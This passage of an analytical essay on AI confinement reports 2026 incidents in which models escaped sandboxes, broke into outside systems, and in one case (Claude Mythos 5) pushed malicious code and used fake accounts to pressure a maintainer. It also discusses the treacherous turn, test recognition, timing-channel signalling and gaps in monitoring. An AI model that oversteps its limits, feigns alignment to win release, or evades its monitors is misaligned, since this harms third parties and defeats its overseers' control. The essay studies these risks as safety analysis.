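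That judgement is plausible, but in the first version the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so no outside process had the authority to make an exception for it. Anthropic had presented this as an advantage over Claude Code. Anthropic also moved some of the tools that connect Claude to other programs out of the virtual machine, because they had been hard to inspect there, tended to break when it was updated, and in some cases needed direct access to software on the user's computer. Customers' administrators now decide which of these tools to allow.

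Babcock and colleagues worried that researchers would break an awkward container to get their work done. At Anthropic, the designers themselves loosened the boundary, deliberately and for sensible reasons. Each such change may weaken security only slightly, but the changes can add up, and a developer who compares each version only with the previous one may not notice how much protection has been lost since the first.

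Cowork's virtual machine also hides the agent's activity from the security software that many companies install on employees' computers to watch for signs of an attack. The software can detect only that the virtual machine is running. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve records of the agent's activity afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company that must monitor all its computers may therefore have to reject the better-confined product or accept that it will learn about problems late.

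### The incidents of 2026

Confinement matters more during training and testing than in a finished product. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October 2026, notes that models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training. Testers may also switch off a model's safeguards to find out how dangerous it can be. In both cases, confinement has to provide much of the protection, and it failed several times in 2026.

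OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) described problems with a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During an internal test, the model improved a method for training small language models. It was told to report the result only on the company's internal messaging system, but it got around its sandbox and submitted the result to a public project. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and later used it. The outcome was harmless and even useful to them, but it shows that developers cannot take back information that has already leaked by stopping the escape.

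OpenAI paused internal access to the model after this and similar incidents. It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole task, because individually acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. The safeguards were deliberately strict at first, and OpenAI has since adjusted them to interrupt users less often.

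Also in July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to target it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were taking part in internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. They got past the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

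On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, detected unusual data transfers from its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* traces them to a cybersecurity challenge it had run 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. On 23 October, it published a follow-up study of one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

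The AISI incident was only partly a failure of confinement. The Institute had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters, so they could reach the outside without breaking out. They used that access to do more than they were supposed to, and a stronger sandbox with the same open connection would not have helped.

In another incident, on 20 September, an internal OpenAI model got online during a training run despite the company's restrictions. It reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the company's kill switch also failed. OpenAI had already spent much of the summer strengthening its research environment.

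Anthropic reported similar problems on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It said Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one case in July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the police objected that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

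These incidents differ in seriousness, and none of the organisations described a model trying to escape permanently. The agents were mostly pursuing a task by means their operators had not allowed. For confinement, the motive makes little difference to the immediate result, because an agent that breaks into a real company does the same damage whether it is trying to solve a test problem or acting out of hostility.

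### What the responses cost

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that staff then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. The company also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. A significant number of research jobs were still on hold when it published the account on 18 August. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a figure.

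It did estimate that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. Automated systems inspect the models' internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which examine the models' actions and stated reasoning. With a fixed amount of computing, a laboratory that monitors this way gets about 83% as much done, because each unit of useful work requires 1.2 units of computing. This loss is noticeable but within the range that Babcock and colleagues expected responsible developers to accept.

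Monitoring is also a limited substitute for a firm boundary. Part of it relies on the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that this text does not always reflect a model's real goals. OpenAI said it had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in this text. Under its August procedures, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they had to pause the work. An agent can do a great deal in that hour if it works much faster than people.

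The September incident led to a broader pause, in which OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped their use with tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, reports that top-level training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. Together with the two weeks in August, that is about 25 days, or 7% of a year. This is only a rough measure of the delay, because the two pauses covered different work and some jobs stopped for longer.

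OpenAI also cut off live internet access during all training of its most advanced models, which now search and browse a stored copy of the web. It intends to keep this rule until it has better safeguards. Kurfürst (2026), in *OpenAI odstřihla trénink AI od internetu*, recalls that people at AI laboratories had recently called such a disconnection almost unworkable. OpenAI's decision suggests that they had overestimated the difficulty, or that the incidents had made them willing to accept much greater drawbacks. The separation is still incomplete because some tests need outside connections to run and to be monitored.

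OpenAI tested the new arrangement by having teams of its strongest models attack it, using hundreds of billions of tokens. Some agents escaped from small virtual machines. Others used the timing of shared hardware to pass signals between machines that were supposed to be separate. seL4's confidentiality proof does not cover such timing channels. OpenAI sent fixes to several widely used open-source projects, which also benefited other developers' sandboxes, and began monitoring for the hidden signals.

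OpenAI reports that the agents found no easy way out that the monitors would have missed, but it expects future models to find flaws it does not yet know about. The result is more informative than a month without incidents would be, because the agents were trying to get out. However, it depends on the agents having tried their best and reported everything they found.

By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This is a tripwire in Bostrom's sense. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, not counting the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. OpenAI's *Towards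 safety cases for frontier AI training* explains that the company also wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, with full safety cases as a long-term aim.

Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations on 9 October. AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests and committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of how it designs tests and test environments. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its testing.

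About eight weeks separate AISI's incident report from that announcement. When a testing body pauses, unlike when a developer does, people lose information about danger. During those weeks, OpenAI concluded that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity, the area in which AISI had stopped its riskiest tests. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a system. If so, developers need more testing at that stage, when a mistake by the testers can do the most harm.

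The responses are also relevant to the prediction that competition will prevent burdensome precautions. OpenAI twice delayed important work while its rivals could continue. Under Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, we would expect this only from a team with a comfortable lead or little enmity towards its rivals. But OpenAI made its largest sacrifices after its models had broken into another company or got online without permission. Waiting for an incident before tightening confinement works only if the laboratory can recover from the first one.

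### Learning from a stored copy of the web

A stored copy of the web holds enough information for a model to practise finding and comparing sources, but it is much less suitable for learning to act. For example, an AI research assistant learning to order laboratory supplies on a live website might fill in a form, learn that a chemical is out of stock and look for another supplier. A stored copy contains only saved pages, so it cannot respond to an order that nobody placed when the copy was made.

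This matters particularly in reinforcement learning, because a system learns from the results of its own actions. If the copy never responds, the assistant can practice reading about chemicals but not handling a failed order. The assistant also misses much of what makes the real web difficult, such as pages that change during use, sites that require a login, and outdated information. A model that has rarely met such obstacles in training may give up too early or try something its developers did not foresee.

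Developers can fill part of this gap by building simulated websites that respond to orders, logins and errors. The earlier objection to simulated worlds was that anyone who can build a convincing one hardly needs the AI. That objection is weak here because an online shop is far easier to simulate than an economy. But each simulation takes work and includes only the problems its builders thought of. On the real web, an AI also has to deal with people who misunderstand messages, change their minds and try to cheat.

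Confinement during training can therefore shift some risk to a later stage. If an agent first uses real websites after release, its early mistakes affect real customers. OpenAI acknowledged in July that test conditions never perfectly match actual use, so it favours a period of limited, monitored use before wider access. This gives the agent some of the experience that offline training left out, while exposing fewer people to its mistakes.

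Testers have a related problem. AISI had given its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Suppose an agent can break into a system only by using a program freely available online. If the testers cut off the internet, the agent fails and they may rate the model as less dangerous than it is. They could copy the program into the sandbox beforehand, but only if they knew to include it, and a capable agent may well find tools they did not think of.

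Besides helping to prevent escapes, a stored web lets developers compare two models under the same conditions, because its pages don't change between tests as live websites can. Developers can also remove pages that give away the answers to a test, so that a high score reflects what the model can work out.

The net loss is hard to estimate because it appears only when the trained model does real work. A laboratory could train two versions of a small model, one on the live web and one on a stored copy of it, and then give both the same live tasks. The second model's score divided by the first's would be a version of *R*, the share of usefulness retained, for a restriction applied during training. Repeating the experiment with a frontier model would be far more expensive, and training on the live web would bring back the risk that led OpenAI to disconnect its training.

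### How often confinement works

The incidents show that present-day systems sometimes get past real restrictions, including those set by well-funded organisations with strong reasons to prevent it. Accounts of these incidents usually leave out the number of training runs, so readers can't calculate how often confinement fails. A single escape would mean a failure rate of 1% if the laboratory had done 100 runs, but 0.0001% if it had done a million.

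AISI did publish such a number, 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. But the agents already had an open internet connection, so the other 112 runs show how the agents behaved, not whether a sandbox would have contained them. The models also had some safety filters switched off and were working on a task that involved attacking computers. The figure would therefore be a poor guide to how an ordinary research assistant would behave in a sandbox.

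Even the number of runs is not enough to judge a sandbox, because a sandbox that no model tries to leave will appear secure. OpenAI reports that its earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, whereas its new long-running model kept trying and found a weakness in the sandbox after an hour. OpenAI could have counted every earlier run as a success, even though the sandbox already had a serious flaw.

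Some escapes may also have gone unnoticed. Before August, OpenAI did not monitor every training run and test in which a model used tools. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false police tip. Developers may also not publish every incident they detect. But a rise in reported incidents could mean that monitoring has improved, so a developer that reports many failures is not necessarily less careful than one that reports none.

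Developers could produce much better evidence by counting escape attempts and reporting how many the confinement stopped. If it stopped all of *n* independent attempts, they could be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 attempts without an escape. OpenAI's exercise may have involved enough attempts for this calculation, but its agents found ways out of some virtual machines, and the company has since repaired those flaws. Developers would have to restart the count after each repair and for each model that is better at finding flaws than the last.

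## Whether good behaviour in confinement justifies release

Most proposals call for releasing an AI system from confinement once it has shown that it deserves trust. The obvious evidence is a long record of good behaviour while confined, but an AI research assistant with bad aims might produce the same record in order to be released.

### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this problem the treacherous turn. If an AI system's goals conflict with its developers' goals, it cooperates while it is weak, because they would retrain it or shut it down if they discovered the conflict. It pursues its own goals openly only when nobody can stop it. The system can behave this way without ill will towards people. Suppose training has left the assistant with the goal of getting as many experiments run as possible, safe or not. Its developers would correct this goal if they discovered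 it, and far fewer experiments would then be run. The assistant therefore has a reason to propose only sensible experiments until it controls the laboratory's equipment.

Feigning good behaviour to win release makes sense only for a system that cares about what happens after the test, understands that its behaviour affects its later access, and can keep up the pretence. BoMAI is designed to care only about its current episode, which is intended to remove the first condition. Waiting is also risky for the system. If the laboratory has a 10% chance each month of retraining or replacing it for unrelated reasons, its goal has only about a 28% chance of lasting a year. The system might therefore act early, while its developers could still stop it, but a laboratory can't rely on this to expose a hostile system.

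Bostrom also described how a good record could mislead a whole field. In his scenario, people notice that smarter systems cause fewer accidents and conclude that intelligence makes AI safer. The record would look the same if the smartest systems had begun to behave well for strategic reasons.

### What a pass is worth

Bayes's rule gives the amount by which a test result should change someone's confidence. Let *q* be the probability, before the test, that a system is untrustworthy. Let *a* be the chance that an untrustworthy system passes and *b* the chance that a trustworthy one does. After a pass, the probability that the system is untrustworthy is

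*aq* / (*aq* + *b*(1 − *q*)).

Suppose *q* is 10% and *b* is 99%, since even a trustworthy system makes occasional mistakes. Out of 1,000 systems, 900 are trustworthy and 891 of those pass. If untrustworthy systems pass 20% of the time, 20 of the other 100 also pass. Then 20 of the 911 systems that pass are untrustworthy, so a pass lowers the risk from 10% to about 2%. If untrustworthy systems recognise the test and pass 90% of the time, 90 of them pass and the risk falls only to about 9%.

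An untrustworthy system can reach the 90% pass rate without recognising every test if it always passes the tests it recognises and passes, say, 20% of the others.

| Share of tests the system recognises | Share it passes | Risk remaining after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2.2% |
| One in eight | 30% | 3.3% |
| Half | 60% | 6.3% |
| Seven in eight | 90% | 9.2% |
| All | 100% | 10.1% |

In the last row, a pass slightly raises the risk, because only trustworthy systems ever fail.

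Failing the test is more informative than passing it. If untrustworthy systems pass 90% of the time, ten of the 100 fail, along with nine of the 900 trustworthy ones, so a failure raises the probability that a system is untrustworthy from 10% to about 53%. Even when many systems recognise the test, failing it can still be a good reason to keep a system confined, but passing it is weak evidence for release.

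### How often models recognise tests

Researchers can count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning, or ask it afterwards what the task was for. The two methods can give very different results. Among Anthropic's 2025 models, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but both could tell tests from real use when asked.

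The gap remained in 2026. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's follow-up study of its July incident, found that Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs. When asked about the purpose of the task, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted the suspicion, so 45% may overstate how often it recognised a test during the task. In the example above, the risk remaining after a pass would be 2.4% if an untrustworthy system recognised 2% of tests, and 5.9% if it recognised 45%.

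A model may also suspect that its surroundings are fake without suspecting that anyone is testing its alignment. In the same simulated tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other models in fewer than 10%.

Models also make the opposite mistake, taking real situations for simulations. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI has found a model reasoning about being in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal use of it, where the work was real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Recognising a test helps a hostile system, but even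 a system that is only trying to finish its task can do harm if it mistakes the real world for a test.

### The Institute's replay

That second kind of mistake seemed to explain the worst behaviour in AISI's July incident, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident to find out how much this explained the attack.

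The researchers went back to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the code. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier steps, so they could change the information it had by editing the summary. They removed wording that misdescribed real people as simulated, then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then continued for up to 50 turns. Another AI system made up the responses to its actions, and nothing reached the internet. Separately, the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

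After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task, but its behaviour hardly changed. With all 16 edits, it continued the attack, or preparations for it, in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. A laboratory would therefore learn little about what its assistant does in the middle of a long task by interviewing it about right and wrong.

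Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as evidence, even though the date was correct. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack to go ahead. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, but they lacked the information about training needed to confirm this.

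To test whether the incident was a fluke, they built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and attacking an uninvolved third party was a tempting way to proceed.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver the attack | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
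| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 refrained from attacking mostly because it met or expected obstacles. It might do worse where an attack is easier. Opus 5.5's reasons are more reassuring, if its written reasoning reflects them accurately.

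Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected an alignment test much more often. Bostrom warned about this kind of ambiguous record, though nothing in the study suggests that the newer models are hiding hostile goals. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment.

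### Realistic tests and safe ones

Confinement therefore involves a second tradeoff, besides the one between safety and usefulness. The more artificial the box, the less a laboratory can infer from behaviour inside it. An artificial box is easier for the model to recognise and removes opportunities to misbehave, so some good behaviour inside it is like GPT-5.5's perfect score. If the research assistant spends a year without a network connection or a budget, its developers learn nothing directly about how it would use either.

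AISI has faced both sides of this tradeoff. Its original test was realistic because the agents had open internet access, but that access also made real people targets. The simulated replay put nobody at risk, but it was so unconvincing to GPT-6 Astra that the researchers excluded that model from their main analysis of the incident.

Better simulations can ease the tradeoff. A laboratory could also plant occasional tests among thousands of ordinary tasks. If the assistant cannot distinguish the tests from the ordinary tasks, it can pass every test only by behaving well in its real work too.

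A patient system might respond by waiting for proof that a situation is real. In one of AISI's simulated challenges, Mythos 5 reasoned that a website must be genuine because nobody running a test could have forged its security certificate, but the simulator had made up the certificate check too. Testers can defeat this strategy as long as they control everything the system observes, but they lose that control when they widen its access.

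### Evidence from inside the model

Besides observing a system's behaviour, developers can train a probe, a simple program that looks for patterns in a neural network's internal activity, such as those that accompany lying. A system probably has much less control over this activity than over what it writes.

Suppose a probe raises an alarm for 70% of untrustworthy systems and 5% of trustworthy ones. The assistant has passed a test that untrustworthy systems pass 90% of the time, and the risk that it is untrustworthy is now 9.2%. If the probe then raises no alarm, the risk falls to about 3.1%. This assumes that untrustworthy systems that pass the test are as likely to set off the probe as those that fail it. The laboratory also has to confirm the 70% figure by trying the probe on untrustworthy systems. It can deliberately train some to be untrustworthy, but a system that became so by accident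 may differ from these internally.

Written reasoning is easier to read than internal activity, and AISI's researchers considered it crucial to understanding the incident, but they could not verify it. Written reasoning about possible harm appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model. Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions appear legitimate. A probe for lying might fail in the same case, since a model that has accepted its own excuse may not be lying in any sense the probe can detect.

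### Widening access in stages

Another response is to make release gradual, so that no single test has to justify all of it. OpenAI moves models from sandboxes to internal use, where it tests their alignment and monitors them closely, and only then releases them to the public. When OpenAI held back its largest planned training run in August, it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment".

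The laboratory might first allow the research assistant to search suppliers' catalogues, then to place small orders that a person approves, and later to place orders without approval. Each stage provides evidence of how the assistant behaves in the real world rather than in a simulation. If it places 3,000 orders without breaking a rule, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the assistant's rate of violations is below 0.1%, provided that later orders resemble the earlier ones. A hostile assistant could place 3,000 honest orders and break a rule only when a later order would give it something worth having.

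Stages are therefore much better at exposing careless or single-minded systems than patient ones. Mythos 5 belonged to the first group, because it attacked in plain view of the people recording it. Stages also limit the damage from a wrong decision, because the laboratory can withdraw a supplier account more easily than it can recover a model that has copied itself elsewhere.

A release decision can also depend on factors other than trust in the model. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of the damage it could cause, not because it had failed a test of its motives. According to Airbus Protect (2026), the company gave access to a limited group of cyber defence partners through an initiative called Project Glasswing. Anthropic expected that it would become appropriate to release equally capable models more widely as defenders strengthened critical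 systems and safeguards improved. Neither condition requires any change in the model. The partners could help meet the first by using the model to find and repair flaws.

The evidence about Mythos Preview's motives was mixed. AISI tested whether models would continue an attempt to sabotage safety research that was already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued in 7% of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. AISI advised interpreting these results cautiously, partly because models increasingly recognise tests. If Anthropic had based its decision on trust alone, it would have had to judge whether 7% was too high and whether Opus 4.7 would behave as well outside a test. Limiting the damage a model can do avoids both questions, but it gives a laboratory no way to release a system whose worst case remains unacceptable.

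### Outside evaluators and safety cases

A developer has a commercial interest in its model passing, so outside evaluators can make the result more credible. Preparing material for them can also help a developer find gaps in its own work. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for break-ins and found three incidents. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, it found a fourth incident in a set the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

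Outside testers are less able than the developer to explain what they find. AISI had full access to the models' written reasoning, but not to the details of training that might explain why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. A model can also recognise a test run by outsiders, and one that can deceive the developer's testers may also deceive independent ones.

A growing number of researchers want developers to use a safety case to explain how all this evidence supports their decision. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage AI companies to produce and share them. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published early guidelines that extend safety cases to training and cover technical safeguards,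 operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI acknowledged that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

A safety case divides a broad claim into smaller ones that people can check. Suppose the laboratory wants to argue that letting the assistant order supplies for three months carries less than a one-in-1,000 chance of serious harm. It might support this with two claims:

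- after its tests, the assistant has at most a 9.2% chance of being untrustworthy;
- an untrustworthy assistant has at most a 1% chance of getting past the spending limits and monitoring.

If a trustworthy assistant adds almost no risk, multiplying them gives about 0.09%, which is just inside the limit. The laboratory does not have to prove that the assistant is trustworthy to make this argument. But a reviewer might find that the 1% came from trials in which no system was seriously trying to get past the safeguards. If the true figure is 10%, the risk is about 0.9%, nine times the limit. The case also covers only this use for these three months. An assistant with a larger budget or new abilities would need a new case.

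### Never letting the system out

Yampolskiy rejects the assumption behind all these replies and argues that people should never release a superintelligent system, however well it has behaved in confinement. A finite number of tests cannot cover every situation the system will meet outside, and a system that is safe when released may change as it learns. A release may also be impossible to reverse. The undecidability of harm gives this argument only limited support, because it rules out a general checker for all programs but not a sound judgement about a particular program.

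The strength of the argument depends on the size of the possible loss. If a good release has value *B* and a bad one causes a loss of *L*, the expected value of release is positive only if the probability of a bad one is below *B*/(*B* + *L*). If the loss is 1,000 times the benefit, that limit is about 0.1%. Starting from a 10% risk, three independent passes are enough if untrustworthy systems pass 20% of the time, but 50 are needed if they pass 90% of the time. Real tests are unlikely to be that independent, because a clue that lets a system recognise one test often lets it recognise the others. For someone who counts human extinction as an infinite loss, no number of passes is enough.

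That reasoning would also rule out building the system, because confinement can fail. Yampolskiy himself doubts that anyone can confine an AI securely for long. If a box had a 2% chance of failing each year, it would be more likely than not to fail within 35 years. A system whose keepers refuse to release it may therefore get out anyway, perhaps after it has become more capable. The policy has to specify which systems it covers, since general-purpose agents are already in use, and every laboratory would have to follow it. A laboratory that adopts it also needs to set a date for switching the system off.

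## Supplement to alignment or replacement for it

If developers can neither release a superintelligence safely nor keep it confined forever, they have to give it good aims or not build it. Most people who have written about confinement accept this. They disagree about how much confinement can contribute before anyone builds a superintelligence, and about whether to work on confinement or alignment first.

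### The case for a temporary role

Bostrom regards capability control as temporary and auxiliary at best. According to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of his book's argument, this is because limits are ineffective against a superintelligence, so people need methods for designing its values. That makes alignment necessary, but confinement may still work on the systems that come before a superintelligence.

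In their work on oracles, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom compare confinement to a prison, which holds petty criminals better than crime bosses because a crime boss may be able to bribe the guards or give orders to people outside.

Babcock and colleagues cite the futurist Ray Kurzweil's claim that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control" and agree that containment is not a long-term solution. They still expect ordinary security tools to make escapes substantially less likely while developers test a system and correct its flaws.

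Yampolskiy is more pessimistic, because he doubts that any method, including alignment, can fully control advanced AI. He thinks the best people can hope for is safer AI, which he considers inadequate when human survival is at stake because "there is no such thing as partial safety". But a precaution that cuts the chance of extinction from 10% to 5% is still extremely valuable, even though humanity either survives or does not.

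### Carlsmith's option control

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that work on alignment has neglected limits on what AI systems can do, because people expected a superintelligence to get around them. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), he writes that a system "goes rogue", or seeks power that people have not given it, if it prefers its best way of doing so to its best way of cooperating. Alignment changes how the system values these options, while option control changes the options themselves, by making rogue behaviour less likely to succeed or cooperation more attractive.

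Suppose the laboratory's research assistant values a successful escape at 100, a failed attempt at 0 and continued cooperation at 20. An attempt that succeeds with probability *p* is worth 100*p* to the assistant, so the assistant will try to escape whenever *p* is above 20%. A box that lowers *p* from 30% to 10% deters the attempt without making escape impossible. The laboratory could also leave *p* at 30% and deter the attempt by making cooperation worth 40. But if the assistant values cooperation at only 0.5, it will try to escape even with a 1% chance of success.

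Carlsmith suggests that developers reward AI systems for cooperating, for example by saving a copy of a system and rewarding it later, once they understand what it wants, or by offering it an amnesty for reporting its own misalignment. The system has to believe such offers, which is harder because people have made false ones in experiments. Some rewards, such as more resources or freedom, would also weaken the confinement. A superintelligence strong enough to take over could take whatever people offered it, so Carlsmith expects rewards to work best on weaker systems. He is wary of threatening systems with punishment, for moral and practical reasons.

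The main difficulty in restricting a system's options is what Carlsmith calls superhuman strategies. These are plans that people could not have thought of beforehand, or could not recognise as dangerous while the system carried them out. Even a recognisable plan may succeed if people check too few actions. For example, if an escape takes five actions and the laboratory checks one action in 100 at random, it has about a 95% chance of missing all five. If it does check one, the system may escape before anybody responds.

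Carlsmith is therefore most hopeful about systems that are too weak to overpower humanity, given its precautions, but capable enough to speed up safety research greatly. Developers could rely heavily on option control while these systems help them learn to align stronger ones. He recommends pursuing both alignment and option control as far as possible, so that either would be enough if the other failed. However, he thinks heavy reliance on option control should be temporary, and that developers need a mature science of alignment by the time they build a superintelligence. He is thus close to Bostrom on superintelligence, but expects far more from confinement before then.

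### Suleyman's order of work

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, wants containment to come before alignment. He wrote on X that "you can't steer something you can't control", and that without containment, alignment is "the equivalent of asking nicely". But MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief* reports that he called both containment and alignment "necessary prerequisites" for releasing superintelligent tools.

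Suleyman also uses "containment" to mean much more than isolating a system. In Marketplace's *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023), he defined it as the ability to slow down or stop any technology at any point in its development or use. By this definition, a law or an agreement between companies could be containment. The claim that people should be able to stop a system before they rely on its having good aims is easier to defend than the claim that they can isolate it completely.

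Suleyman (2025) argues in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that people will have to contain and align a self-improving system "constantly, in perpetuity". He writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how to guarantee its safety. In response, Microsoft aims for systems that specialise in particular problems and have limited autonomy. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that the company will put human control ahead of maximum capability.

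Suleyman hopes that such systems can deliver almost all the benefits of AI. His best example is Microsoft's diagnostic system, which solved 85% of a set of very difficult medical cases, while doctors solved about 20% at most. This is good evidence that a specialised system can be very useful when a doctor can act on its answer, but weaker evidence about work that combines many fields or requires the system to act on its own.

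Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, applies the same priorities to the company's own models. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. These rules concern how a model chooses to behave, so they are a form of alignment. They would also make confinement easier, because a model that would rather fail than break a rule does not look for ways around its restrictions. In practice, Microsoft therefore can't complete containment before it begins alignment, because containment depends partly on how it trains the model.

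### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose a system does serious harm only if it is misaligned and its box fails. The risk is then

P(harm) = P(misaligned) × P(box fails, given that the system is misaligned).

If a system has a 10% chance of being misaligned and its box has an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of both is 1%. If the box fails half the time when the system is misaligned, the chance of both is 5%.

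A laboratory could easily mistake the second case for the first. Suppose 10% of all systems are misaligned, and the laboratory's box fails for 10% of all systems. That failure rate could come from a box that fails 50% of the time against misaligned systems and about 5.6% of the time against aligned ones. The laboratory therefore can't tell which risk it faces from the overall failure rate, and would need to measure how the box performs against systems that are trying to get out.

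Failures of alignment and confinement are likely to be related. Babcock and colleagues describe the theory that an advanced AI with almost any goal will also seek to preserve itself and acquire resources. If so, a misaligned system has a reason to look for flaws in its box that an aligned one may lack. A laboratory in a hurry may also do both its training and its security badly.

| Chance that the system is misaligned | Chance that the box fails against a misaligned system | Risk of harm |
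|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% (no box) | 10% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 25% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 1% |

The last row shows how reliable confinement would have to be to replace alignment. If the laboratory gave up on alignment and the chance of misalignment rose to 90%, the box could fail only about once in 90 attempts by misaligned systems to keep the risk at 1%. If alignment work held that chance at 10%, the box could fail nine times as often for the same risk.

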